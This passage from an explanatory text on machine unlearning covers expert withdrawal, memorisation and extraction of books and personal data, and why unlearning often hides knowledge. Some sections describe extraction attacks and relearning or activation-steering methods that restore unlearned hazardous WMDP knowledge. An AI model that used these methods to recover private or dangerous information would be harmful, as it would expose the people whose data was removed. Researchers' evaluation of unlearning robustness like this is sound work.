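The router has a separate row of numbers for each expert. The row starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, and the owner then trains it along with the expert. If the owner withdraws, the developer deletes the expert and its row, and the rest of the model needs no further training.

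The final model has the public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The researchers assembled these datasets themselves to stand in for private ones. They also tried an optional last step, tuning all the router's rows together on public text. The table gives some of the scores, where higher is better.

| Model | Average of all tests | Mathematics | Code | News writing |
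|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Eight experts, router not tuned | 51.3 | 52.1 | 18.6 | 78.2 |
| Eight experts, router tuned | 52.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

Shi and colleagues report an average improvement of 41 per cent over the public model, but the averages in their table imply about 24 per cent. Keeping the experts separate can moderately reduce performance. In a smaller version with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a conventional model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 with twice as much computation. With equal computation, the conventional model scored 46.3.

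When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. This was a fairly easy test, because the public model already wrote news almost as well as the full one. Removing the mathematics expert would presumably hurt much more, since the public model scored only 8.2 in that subject. The more useful an owner's data is, the more ability the model loses when the owner withdraws it, so the developer may be reluctant to honour the withdrawal.

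Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert guarantees the complete removal of its data, which is true only if the router has not been tuned. For tuning, each owner selects public documents that resemble its private data, using a classifier trained on that data. The tuning then adjusts every expert's row in the router on the combined selection. After an owner withdraws, the remaining rows still reflect the documents it chose and the presence of its expert during tuning. The trace is probably tiny, but a strict guarantee would require retuning the router without that owner or using the untuned router, which has a slightly lower average score.

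The owner also has to withdraw either its whole dataset or none of it. If a newspaper contributed the news expert and a person mentioned in one article asked for erasure, the newspaper would have to retrain the expert or withdraw all its articles. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces some of FlexOlmo's full-size experts with low-rank adapters, which are smaller, so a newspaper could perhaps train a separate expert for each year of its archive and then retrain or withdraw only the one for that article's year.

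Withdrawal also can't undo anything that happened while the expert was in use. To see how much an outsider could extract, the researchers took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and had the model continue the first 32 tokens of each ten times. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost exactly, and an ordinary copy of the public model trained further on the mathematics data reproduced 1.6 per cent. The public model, which hadn't seen the documents, reproduced 0.1 per cent, because some texts continue predictably. These rates are low, but they would be unacceptable for medical records, and Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train with differential privacy. The institute has also published the weights, so an owner who withdraws can't recall the copies that other people already have.

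Nobody can withdraw data from the public model in this way. Its trillion tokens all shaped the same weights, so reliably removing one page means training the model again, unless the developer reserved some parameters for particular knowledge during pretraining. The seven other experts would then also need retraining, because each was trained to work with the old public expert. If the public text included a web page with Marsh's diagnosis, withdrawing every other expert would not remove it.

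## Why a document cannot be located in pretrained weights

Suppose a developer pretrained a model on billions of web pages, including the web page with Elena Marsh's diagnosis. The developer can delete its copy of the page, but that doesn't change the weights. No adapter or expert holds the page's influence separately, so nobody knows which weights to change, or by how much.

### Training as a chain of updates

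Pretraining repeats one small step a great many times. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token. The training software calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were, and the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight grew slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

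The gradient depends on the batch and also on the current weights, which every earlier batch has already changed.

A minimal example has one weight w, and each "document" is a number x. The loss is ½(w − x)<sup>2</sup>, so the gradient is w − x. With a step size of 0.5, each update moves the weight halfway towards x. The weight starts at 0, and the developer trains first on x = 4 and then on x = 0.

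| What the developer does | Calculation | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on 4, then on 0 | 0 + 2 = 2, then 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Trains on 0 only | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Trains on both, then subtracts the update recorded for 4 | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 |

Removing the first document should give a weight of 0, but subtracting its recorded update gives −1. The second document lowered the weight by 1 only because the first had raised it to 2, so part of the first document's influence is in the update logged under the second. The order also matters, since training on 0 and then on 4 would give a final weight of 2 instead of 1.

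The mistake is easy to correct in this example because each later update halves whatever the first document left behind. In a real network, the effect passed on depends on all the weights and on the content of the later documents. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) approximates the final weights as the starting weights plus two sums. The first sum, 2 in the example, adds up the updates that the documents would have caused at the starting weights, and a developer can easily subtract one document's share of it. The second sum, −1 in the example, corrects for the weights having already moved when each document arrived.

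Removing a document from the main terms of this correction takes a separate calculation for almost every training step. If each batch contains one document, this takes about as much computation as the original training. Larger batches reduce the computation, but the result is still an approximation around the starting weights, which is unlikely to be accurate after a long pretraining run. Thudi and colleagues left the correction unchanged, and their estimate of the resulting error grew almost in proportion to the number of training steps. They tested this on small image classifiers, which need far fewer steps than a language model.

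A method called amnesiac machine learning keeps a log of updates and subtracts them on request. Storing that log would be a problem for a language model, because one update to a model with 8 billion weights takes up 32 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, and 100,000 updates would take up 3.2 petabytes. Each update also comes from a whole batch, so subtracting the one that involved Marsh's page would remove part of what the model learned from every other page in the batch.

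### Why each weight serves many facts

A language model doesn't have room for a separate record of every document. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the capacity of small models by training them on strings of random tokens, as Tan and colleagues did with adapters. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. As the number of strings grew, the total that each model memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

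At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could memorise about 29 billion bits. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. Even if each token carries only three bits of information, as in ordinary prose, the training data contains 45 trillion bits, more than 1,500 times the model's capacity.

The capacity figure varies with the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per weight when models memorised random labels, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about two bits per weight for facts. At any of these figures, the training text is far larger than the model's capacity.

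When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then began to do better on text they had not seen. One explanation the researchers offer is that a full model has to share information between examples. This is only indirect evidence that individual weights are used for many facts, because it concerns the whole model's capacity. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, cited in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026), give more specific evidence. They found that a model trained on several versions of a biography can encode all the facts about a person in the numbers that represent the person's name. Changing those numbers to remove Marsh's epilepsy could also affect what the model knows about her job or birthplace.

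### Why one fact has many sources

The developer would also have to find every document from which the model learned the fact. Marsh's sister may have written about the epilepsy in a blog, and a local newspaper may have reported on Marsh's sponsored walk for an epilepsy charity. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set, the list of data whose effect a developer wants to remove, can easily omit documents like these.

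*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still continue passages in four places in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which the model had very probably learned from other sources. Removing Coates's book from another model's training data would leave those quotations in place.

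A model can also infer a fact that no document states. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, cites an experiment in which large models guessed traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85 per cent accuracy. If Marsh has written online about a drug she takes and about giving up her driving licence, a model could guess that she has epilepsy. The never-stored standard permits this guess. But when a model gives the right diagnosis, the developer can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from the note, the newspaper or an inference.

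### Measuring memorised text

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce the wording of a particular text. General knowledge is what it can apply to texts it has never seen, such as the rules of grammar or the fact that epilepsy can affect driving. Morris and colleagues separate the two by measuring how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode a text than a reference model that represents general patterns. Suppose the reference model gives "epilepsy" a probability of 1 in 64 after "Elena Marsh has", so encoding the word takes six bits. If the trained model gives it a probability of 1 in 2, it needs only one bit, so it has memorised five bits about her.

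Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models for memorised passages from 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, at each step giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90 per cent chance would produce all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

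The results differ greatly between books and between models. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. But passages extracted from it covered about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and less than 0.4 per cent of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* at the thresholds reported. For *The Alchemist*, coverage was 49 per cent in the Llama model, but about 4 and 6 per cent in DeepSeek and Qwen models of similar size. An average across a training set is therefore a poor guide to how much of any particular document a model has memorised.

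The researchers also generated nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book from its opening text, "Mr. and Mrs. D". Their program inserted a new chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped, but supplied no further text from the book. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. As a control, they tested the Llama models on books published after training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the models gave no passage from these books a probability near the threshold, so the method rarely counts a lucky guess as memorization.

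However, it can miss memorised text. When the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B with 800 tokens of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* instead of 50, coverage rose from about 12.5 to nearly 80 per cent. A test for exact wording also misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had practically no chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing with at most five edits. Commercial models can also reproduce whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

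Marsh would care more about the fact than the wording. Staufer tested whether 15 models had learned facts about 200 people, using sentences such as "Jane's profession is biologist". He compared the probability of the true answer with that of false ones, adjusting for what a model would predict from a similar name, and counted the fact as learned if the true answer ranked first. Models had learned more facts about people with a larger presence on the web, and larger models had learned more overall. A model is therefore less likely to have learned facts about a private patient mentioned on one page than about a celebrity, but neither Staufer's result nor the low averages for books can rule out that it has.

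### How the wording of training texts affects removal

The way training data presents a fact can affect how hard the fact is to remove. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri tested this with invented biographies, whose facts could not have been in the models' earlier training data. They fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion weights on the same facts in different wordings, then used standard unlearning methods to remove some of the facts. Their score measures how well a model retains other facts as it loses the chosen ones, and a score of 0.5 means it loses both at the same rate.

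Facts the model had learned from three paraphrases were harder to remove than facts it had learned from one sentence. Paraphrasing the facts to be kept made it easier to remove the others, probably because the model had learned the kept facts more firmly. Paraphrasing both groups of facts improved removal overall.

Removal was hardest when a paragraph mixed facts to remove with facts to keep. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each text stated a single fact, but nearly all fell to about 0.5 for mixed paragraphs, so the methods were barely selective. Removal worked better when the researchers targeted everything in a paragraph or when each fact had its own sentence. Wu and colleagues suggest that shared wording makes the model learn the facts together, which makes them hard to separate.

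Most real documents mix facts in this way. A sentence like "Ms Marsh, a 34-year-old teacher with epilepsy, is allergic to penicillin" contains one fact she may want removed and others a clinic would want to keep. The researchers studied only fine-tuned models because they could not control the data of a large pretraining run. Pretraining probably makes separation even harder, because the same facts appear in many more wordings and contexts, but their experiment doesn't test that.

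### Retraining without the document

Training a new model from scratch without the document avoids having to find the document's influence in the old weights. Researchers also judge other removal methods against this retrained model, because it never stored the document. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the documents, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights. A removal method is therefore exact if the models it could produce have the same probability distribution as the models that retraining could produce. A method that only matches a retrained model's answers to a list of test questions does not meet this standard.

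The cost of training depends on the size of the model and its data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that is 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 500,000 hours, so a thousand of them would take three weeks. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $1 million. A model with 400 billion weights trained on the same text would need 50 times as much computation, cost about $50 million, and occupy 10,000 processors for more than three months.

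These are rough estimates for the main training run alone. The developer would also have to repeat the fine-tuning and safety tests, and anyone who had built an adapter on the old model would have to retrain it. Sharded training can reduce the cost, but only if the developer chose it beforehand. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that France's data protection regulator accepts the very high cost of retraining as a possible reason to refuse an erasure request, while some legal scholars argue that people are entitled to retraining. It also points out that other companies adapt and redistribute models, often without the knowledge of the people whose data is in them. Retraining the original doesn't change those copies.

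A model retrained without a text may still produce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues pretrained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. Their main model, with 1.6 billion weights, did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still produced up to about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences word for word, depending on its size.

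The researchers searched the original training data for a random sample of the sequences that came back, and found near-copies of all of them. A copy with a different punctuation mark, for instance, could escape the filter. Their strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, and the share that came back fell to about 1 per cent. Much of the text that still came back was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals.

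In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on versions of a short text in which random tokens replaced some of the original ones. Even with about half the tokens replaced in each version, a model with only 0.5 billion weights learned to reproduce the original, although no version contained it in full. A developer who deletes every exact match for Marsh's note from the training data could therefore still leave enough fragments for a model to reconstruct it.

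Retraining in these experiments removed the influence of the deleted text, but other documents supplied the same content. If the newspaper article about Marsh stays in the training data, a model retrained without the clinic's note may still give her diagnosis. To remove the diagnosis itself, the developer would have to find and delete every document that states or implies it, including some that other people have good reason to publish.

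### Why the weights don't show which documents the developer used

The one-weight example also shows why an auditor can't identify the training data from the finished model. Training on 4 and then on 0 gives a weight of 1, but so does training on 0 and then on 2. Someone who sees only the 1 can't tell whether 4 was in the data.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest developer might exploit this. The developer looks for batches that omit the unwanted document but would have caused almost the same updates, and records them in the training log in place of the real ones. The log then appears to prove that the model never used the document, even though the developer hasn't changed any weights. The researchers found such substitutes for standard image models and concluded that an auditor has to examine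 the training process as well as its result.

Later work suggests that this forgery is hard to do convincingly. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the substitute batches in existing attacks caused detectably different updates. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that, under certain assumptions, a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to cause nearly the same update, although someone might still construct one that does. But an auditor needs a detailed log of the training run to compare updates, so neither result helps someone who has downloaded only the finished weights.

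Membership inference tests whether a model predicts a document better than it would have without training on it. The simplest version classifies any document whose loss is below a cutoff as training data. Morris and colleagues found that this works worse as the training set grows relative to the model. They predict from their measurements that it is no better than guessing for a typical document once a model has been trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per weight.

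Even a low loss would be weak evidence that the model was trained on the document. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a convincing test needs a known false positive rate. Measuring that rate requires running the test on comparable models trained without the document, which usually only the developer can make. Planting a random code in a document before publication avoids the need for these models, because a model that hasn't seen the code is no more likely to give it a low loss than any other random code. Marsh's note contains no such code. Extracting a long, distinctive passage is also good evidence that the model learned the text, but it doesn't identify the document the text came from, as Liu and colleagues' near-copies show.

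A negative result is even weaker evidence. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues subtracted an example's recorded updates from 27 models and compared the results with models retrained without that example. The altered models' scores on a membership test had almost no relation to how close their weights were to those of the retrained models. If such a test finds no sign of Marsh's note, the note may not have been in the training data, may have had no lasting effect on the weights, or may have left information that the test was too weak to detect. The developer's training data records could show whether the page was included, but an outsider with only the weights can't check them.

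## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Retraining a large model for every removal request costs too much, so most unlearning methods train the finished model a little further. The developer supplies a forget set, such as the documents that mention Elena Marsh's epilepsy, and usually a retain set of text on which the model should keep performing well. Afterwards the model may no longer give her diagnosis, either because the information has left the weights or because the model has learned not to state it. These two cases may look the same to someone who only asks the model questions, but if the information is still there, further training or a differently worded question may bring it back.

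### Three training objectives

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, and gradient ascent raises it. On its own this soon ruins the model, so developers usually add a term that keeps the loss on the retain set low. The combined method is called gradient difference, and its training software tries to make this number as small as possible:

−(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

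The developer chooses α, which controls how much the retain set counts. The method's weakness is that its loss has no upper limit. For a single word, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Lowering the probability of "epilepsy" from 0.5 to 0.001 raises the loss from 0.7 to 6.9. Lowering it to one in a million raises the loss to 13.8, although users would hardly notice the difference. Training can therefore continue long after the answer has disappeared and damage the model's other abilities.

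Making a forgotten answer as improbable as possible is also the wrong target. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined a model retrained without the forget set of TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors. The model's probabilities for the missing answers varied widely, because the remaining data makes some of them easier to guess. An objective that rewards the lowest log-likelihood can also favour gibberish over a plausible answer. In the paper's comparison of three responses to one question, the original model's correct answer had a log-likelihood of −0.007, the retrained model's plausible invention −1.00, and a broken model's output, the word "keen" repeated, −1.50.

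Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. It compares p, the probability the model now gives a forget text, with p<sub>0</sub>, the probability it gave before unlearning. The formula in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies to:

(2/β) × the average of log(1 + (p/p<sub>0</sub>)<sup>β</sup>)

This number cannot fall below zero, and the developer's choice of β controls how soon NPO's push fades. If β is 1, the push starts at the full strength of gradient ascent, then drops to 18 per cent of that strength once the text is ten times less likely than before, and to 2 per cent once it is a hundred times less likely. Lu and colleagues object that very unlikely text, which may be gibberish, still gets the best score.

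Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model instead of its output probabilities. As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. RMU adjusts the weights in a few layers to minimise the sum of two terms:

- **On the forget set:** the average of ‖h − c·u‖<sup>2</sup>, which pushes the activations h towards a random list of numbers u, scaled by c.
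- **On the retain set:** α times the average of ‖h − h<sub>0</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>, which holds the activations close to h<sub>0</sub>, their values before unlearning.

RMU appeared in 2024 together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When a question concerns the forget set, RMU makes the model's later layers receive numbers that contain little information about it.

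Each of these methods can make a model fail questions about the forget set, but none of their objectives measures whether the information is still in the weights.

### Retraining on some facts and testing the others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that does. It needs facts that nobody could work out from one another, for example that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that the game Pac-Man came out in 1980. The test has three steps:

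1. Unlearn all the facts, 785 in each main experiment.
2. Retrain the model on 628 of them.
3. Ask about the other 157, which the retraining left out.

Learning when Pac-Man came out doesn't help anyone work out when a Spanish king's reign began. If the model fails the 157 questions after unlearning and answers them after retraining on other facts, the retraining can't have supplied the answers, so they must still have been in the weights. Unlearning probably trained the model not to answer this kind of question in general, and retraining on some of the facts reverses that for the others too.

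Deeb and Roger mainly used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They chose three sets of facts that it had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. They tried gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. In the main comparison, they limited the unlearning so that accuracy on the material to be retained fell by no more than 5 per cent.

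For every method and on all three sets, the unlearned models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because each question had four options and random guessing gets about 25 per cent right. If the original model scores 68 per cent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of 60, and the unlearned model has regained (60 − 25) / (68 − 25), or about four fifths, of the original's lead over guessing.

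Even when Deeb and Roger applied the unlearning method RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retained material fell to 25 per cent, the model still did well on the held-out years after retraining.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge known to be hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the birthdays unchanged. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining brought it back to 83 per cent. The result is less conclusive when the test recovers nothing, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts might then fail to uncover the others.

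### The birthdays that did not come back

Deeb and Roger found one exception. They fine-tuned a model on randomly generated names and birth years, then unlearned them. After RMU, retraining again recovered most of the facts. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35 per cent. A model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31.2 per cent after the same retraining. If the fine-tuned model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate of 35 per cent is only a few points above that score, so little or nothing was left to recover.

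The first version of the paper reported the opposite. A reviewer's question about duplicates led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names in the data appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they corrected the list, most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can reverse. The birthdays may also have been easier to remove because they appeared only in the fine-tuning data, whereas a pretrained fact such as the accession of a king appears in a great many documents. The birthdays were also random and unrelated to one another, which seems a weaker explanation because the exact years of historical events are nearly as unrelated, and those did come back.

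The exception limits what TOFU and similar benchmarks can show about unlearning. Researchers using them fine-tune a model on invented facts and then try to remove those facts, so a method that succeeds there may still fail on a page from pretraining. The result comes from a single dataset, and later experiments have recovered facts learned in fine-tuning, so the clinic can't assume that notes used in fine-tuning would be easier to remove than a web page used in pretraining.

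### Recovery through similar wording and other languages

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on TOFU and made it unlearn 10 of the 200 authors. They then tested what kind of further training would bring back those authors' full names. One training set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the test questions.

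The similarly worded questions worked far better, although they never mentioned the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, they restored forgotten names within a few updates, while the questions about the same authors restored none. This is good evidence that the names were still stored, because the questions about the same authors contained the missing names and should have worked better if the model had been learning them afresh.

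TOFU's answers follow a pattern, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning lowered the probability of the pattern more than that of the name. Training on other authors restored the pattern, and the name returned with it. An earlier benchmark study had attributed this kind of recovery to shared subject matter, but its training sets differed in size, so the number of updates differed too. When Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of updates, "lorem ipsum" filler text restored forgotten answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about him did.

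To fix this, they paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that the method can't succeed by suppressing one sentence pattern. With paraphrased questions, the names did not return after 50 steps of gradient ascent. The model also kept more of its knowledge of the other authors, scoring 0.31 instead of 0.16 on a combined measure with a maximum of 1, though both scores suggest considerable damage. The test counts only exact full names, so a model that produced half a name would be counted as having forgotten it.

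Unlearning in one language may also leave a fact available in another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The researchers taught models the facts in one language, made them unlearn the facts about two authors in the same language or a different one, and asked questions in all five languages. For unlearning, they mainly trained the model to reply that it didn't know. One model taught in Turkish answered 99 per cent of the Turkish questions correctly before unlearning. The table shows how far that score fell.

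| Language used for unlearning | Fall in the Turkish score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Turkish | 95 |
| English | 55 |
| German | 29 |
| Chinese | 17 |
| Russian | 16 |

Similarly, a model taught in English still answered about 76 per cent of the English questions after unlearning in German, down from 93 per cent. Well-known facts often appear in pretraining data in many languages, so a developer who unlearns a fact only in English may well miss some of what the model learned from the other languages.

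Xiang and colleagues also compared the models' activations before and after unlearning. The early and middle layers processed the questions much as before, and most of the change came in the last layers, which turn the result into words. The researchers then shifted the activations while the model was running and measured how many answers returned. They calculated the shift from data on other authors, without using the forgotten facts. It recovered about half of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90 per cent in a Gemma model, while random shifts recovered much less.

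The model's weights did not change during this test, so it can't have relearned the facts. The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the shift that worked best on the forgotten questions. Both studies recovered fine-tuned facts, including after gradient ascent, so the birthday result doesn't apply to all fine-tuned facts. Why the birthdays behaved differently is still unclear.

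### Looking for traces in the activations

An auditor who has the weights can also look for traces without changing the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's activations whether a TOFU question belonged to the forget set. It then estimated, in bits, how much of this information the original and unlearned models had in common. If half the questions belong to the forget set, one bit is enough to tell every time. The table gives results for a Llama model, and its last column converts the bits into the equivalent rate of correct guesses, assuming this even split. Forget quality measures how closely the outputs match those of a retrained model, with 1 as a perfect match.

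| Method | Forget quality | Information left, in bits | Equivalent correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.41 | 86% |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.32 | 82% |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.26 | 79% |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.08 | 67% |
| Retraining without the forget set | 1.00 | 0.002 | 53% |

Unlearning tended to be easier to reverse when more of the information was left over. The amount left over correlated with the success of two recovery methods at 0.45 to 0.71 across three model families, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard membership inference test.

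RMU has the best score of the unlearning methods in this table, yet Deeb and Roger recovered most of the pretrained facts after using it. Both results can hold because RMU scrambles the activations that the probes read. Deeb and Roger also noted that probes do poorly on RMU models that still output the knowledge when prompted in the right way, so a low probe score is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

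A high score is also ambiguous, because the probes detect whether a question belongs to the forget set, not what the answer is. Unlearning may make the model process those questions unusually, and a probe could detect that even if the facts were gone. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026) report more direct evidence that facts survive. They tested 15 methods on three datasets and found that unlearned models still recalled paraphrased answers and kept the target facts in their middle layers.

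### Telling resistance from damage

A model that regains nothing in a relearning test may simply be broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) used 12 methods to unlearn the WMDP material from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, then gave the unlearned models the same limited retraining and measured how much accuracy returned. The results for 11 of the methods fell into three groups.

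| Effect of unlearning on the model | Methods | Accuracy regained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any change | Three less common methods | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Clear change, general ability mostly intact | RMU, NPO and three others | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| General damage | Gradient ascent, gradient difference and one other | 0 to 1.2 |

The models that had hardly changed had nothing to regain. The damaged models regained almost nothing because they could no longer do much at all. Gradient difference, for example, had cut accuracy by 55 per cent on the forget set and by 59 per cent on neighbouring subjects such as college biology. Judged only by the amount regained, both groups would seem more secure than RMU, which regained 27 points.

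TRIAGE helps distinguish these cases by measuring how sensitive the loss on a text is to each weight, and how much that sensitivity changes during unlearning. It does this for the forget set, related text that the model should keep, and unrelated text. RMU changed the measure by 7.1, 6.0 and 0.2 per cent respectively. Gradient difference changed it by 2.8, 4.7 and 11.4 per cent, so it affected unrelated text the most. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that a large change on the forget set doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, since suppression can also cause it.

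The grouping depends on the model and the settings as well as the method. RMU barely changed a larger Qwen model, and Deeb and Roger chose settings for gradient difference that limited the loss of other knowledge to 5 per cent. This simple limit helps avoid mistaking damage to the model for removal.

Xiao and colleagues propose a method that is meant to resist relearning without this damage. A model's activations vary much more along some directions than along others. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90 per cent of that change. They estimate the share that relearning reverses along any one direction as:

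1 − e<sup>−cσ²T</sup>

Here σ<sup>2</sup> is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. If cσ<sup>2</sup>T is 3 for a dominant direction, relearning reverses 95 per cent of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 3 per cent.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the objective, so the unlearning acts mainly on the remaining ones. They combined it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which changes the outputs of the feed-forward layers until they no longer resemble the originals. They also tested an earlier technique, CIR, which filters the dominant directions out of the weight updates. The table shows the percentage of cybersecurity questions answered correctly when they ran Deeb and Roger's test. The original model scored 57.6%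 on these questions and 65.1% on general knowledge.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

With both techniques, the score after relearning was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. General knowledge was almost unchanged, so general damage to the model can't explain the low score. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. When each was added alone to MLP Breaking, CIR lowered the score after relearning by 18.6 points and MCU by 3.8.

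The formula also predicts that recovery along the minor directions will be slow but possible. With a hundred times as many steps, relearning would reverse 95 per cent of the change there too. Xiao and colleagues argue that the relearning signal along these directions largely averages out, so an attacker could not reliably rebuild them. However, their mathematics treats the model as approximately linear, and they leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions) to later work.

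### Recovery or fast new learning

In a relearning test, new learning can also look like recovery. If researchers retrain a model on Marsh's note and it then outputs her diagnosis, the retraining may simply have supplied it. A model that has lost a subject may also pick it up again quickly because it retains knowledge of related subjects, just as someone who speaks Spanish and Italian will learn Portuguese quickly without ever having known it.

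Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by testing the model only on facts that the retraining left out and that can't be inferred from the facts it included. This method doesn't work well for a skill such as programming, because learning one part of it helps with the rest. For skills, researchers need to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the skill.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages until the two nearly matched. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean almost perfectly. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned the language much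 faster than the English-only model did. They found the same pattern with multiplication and division.

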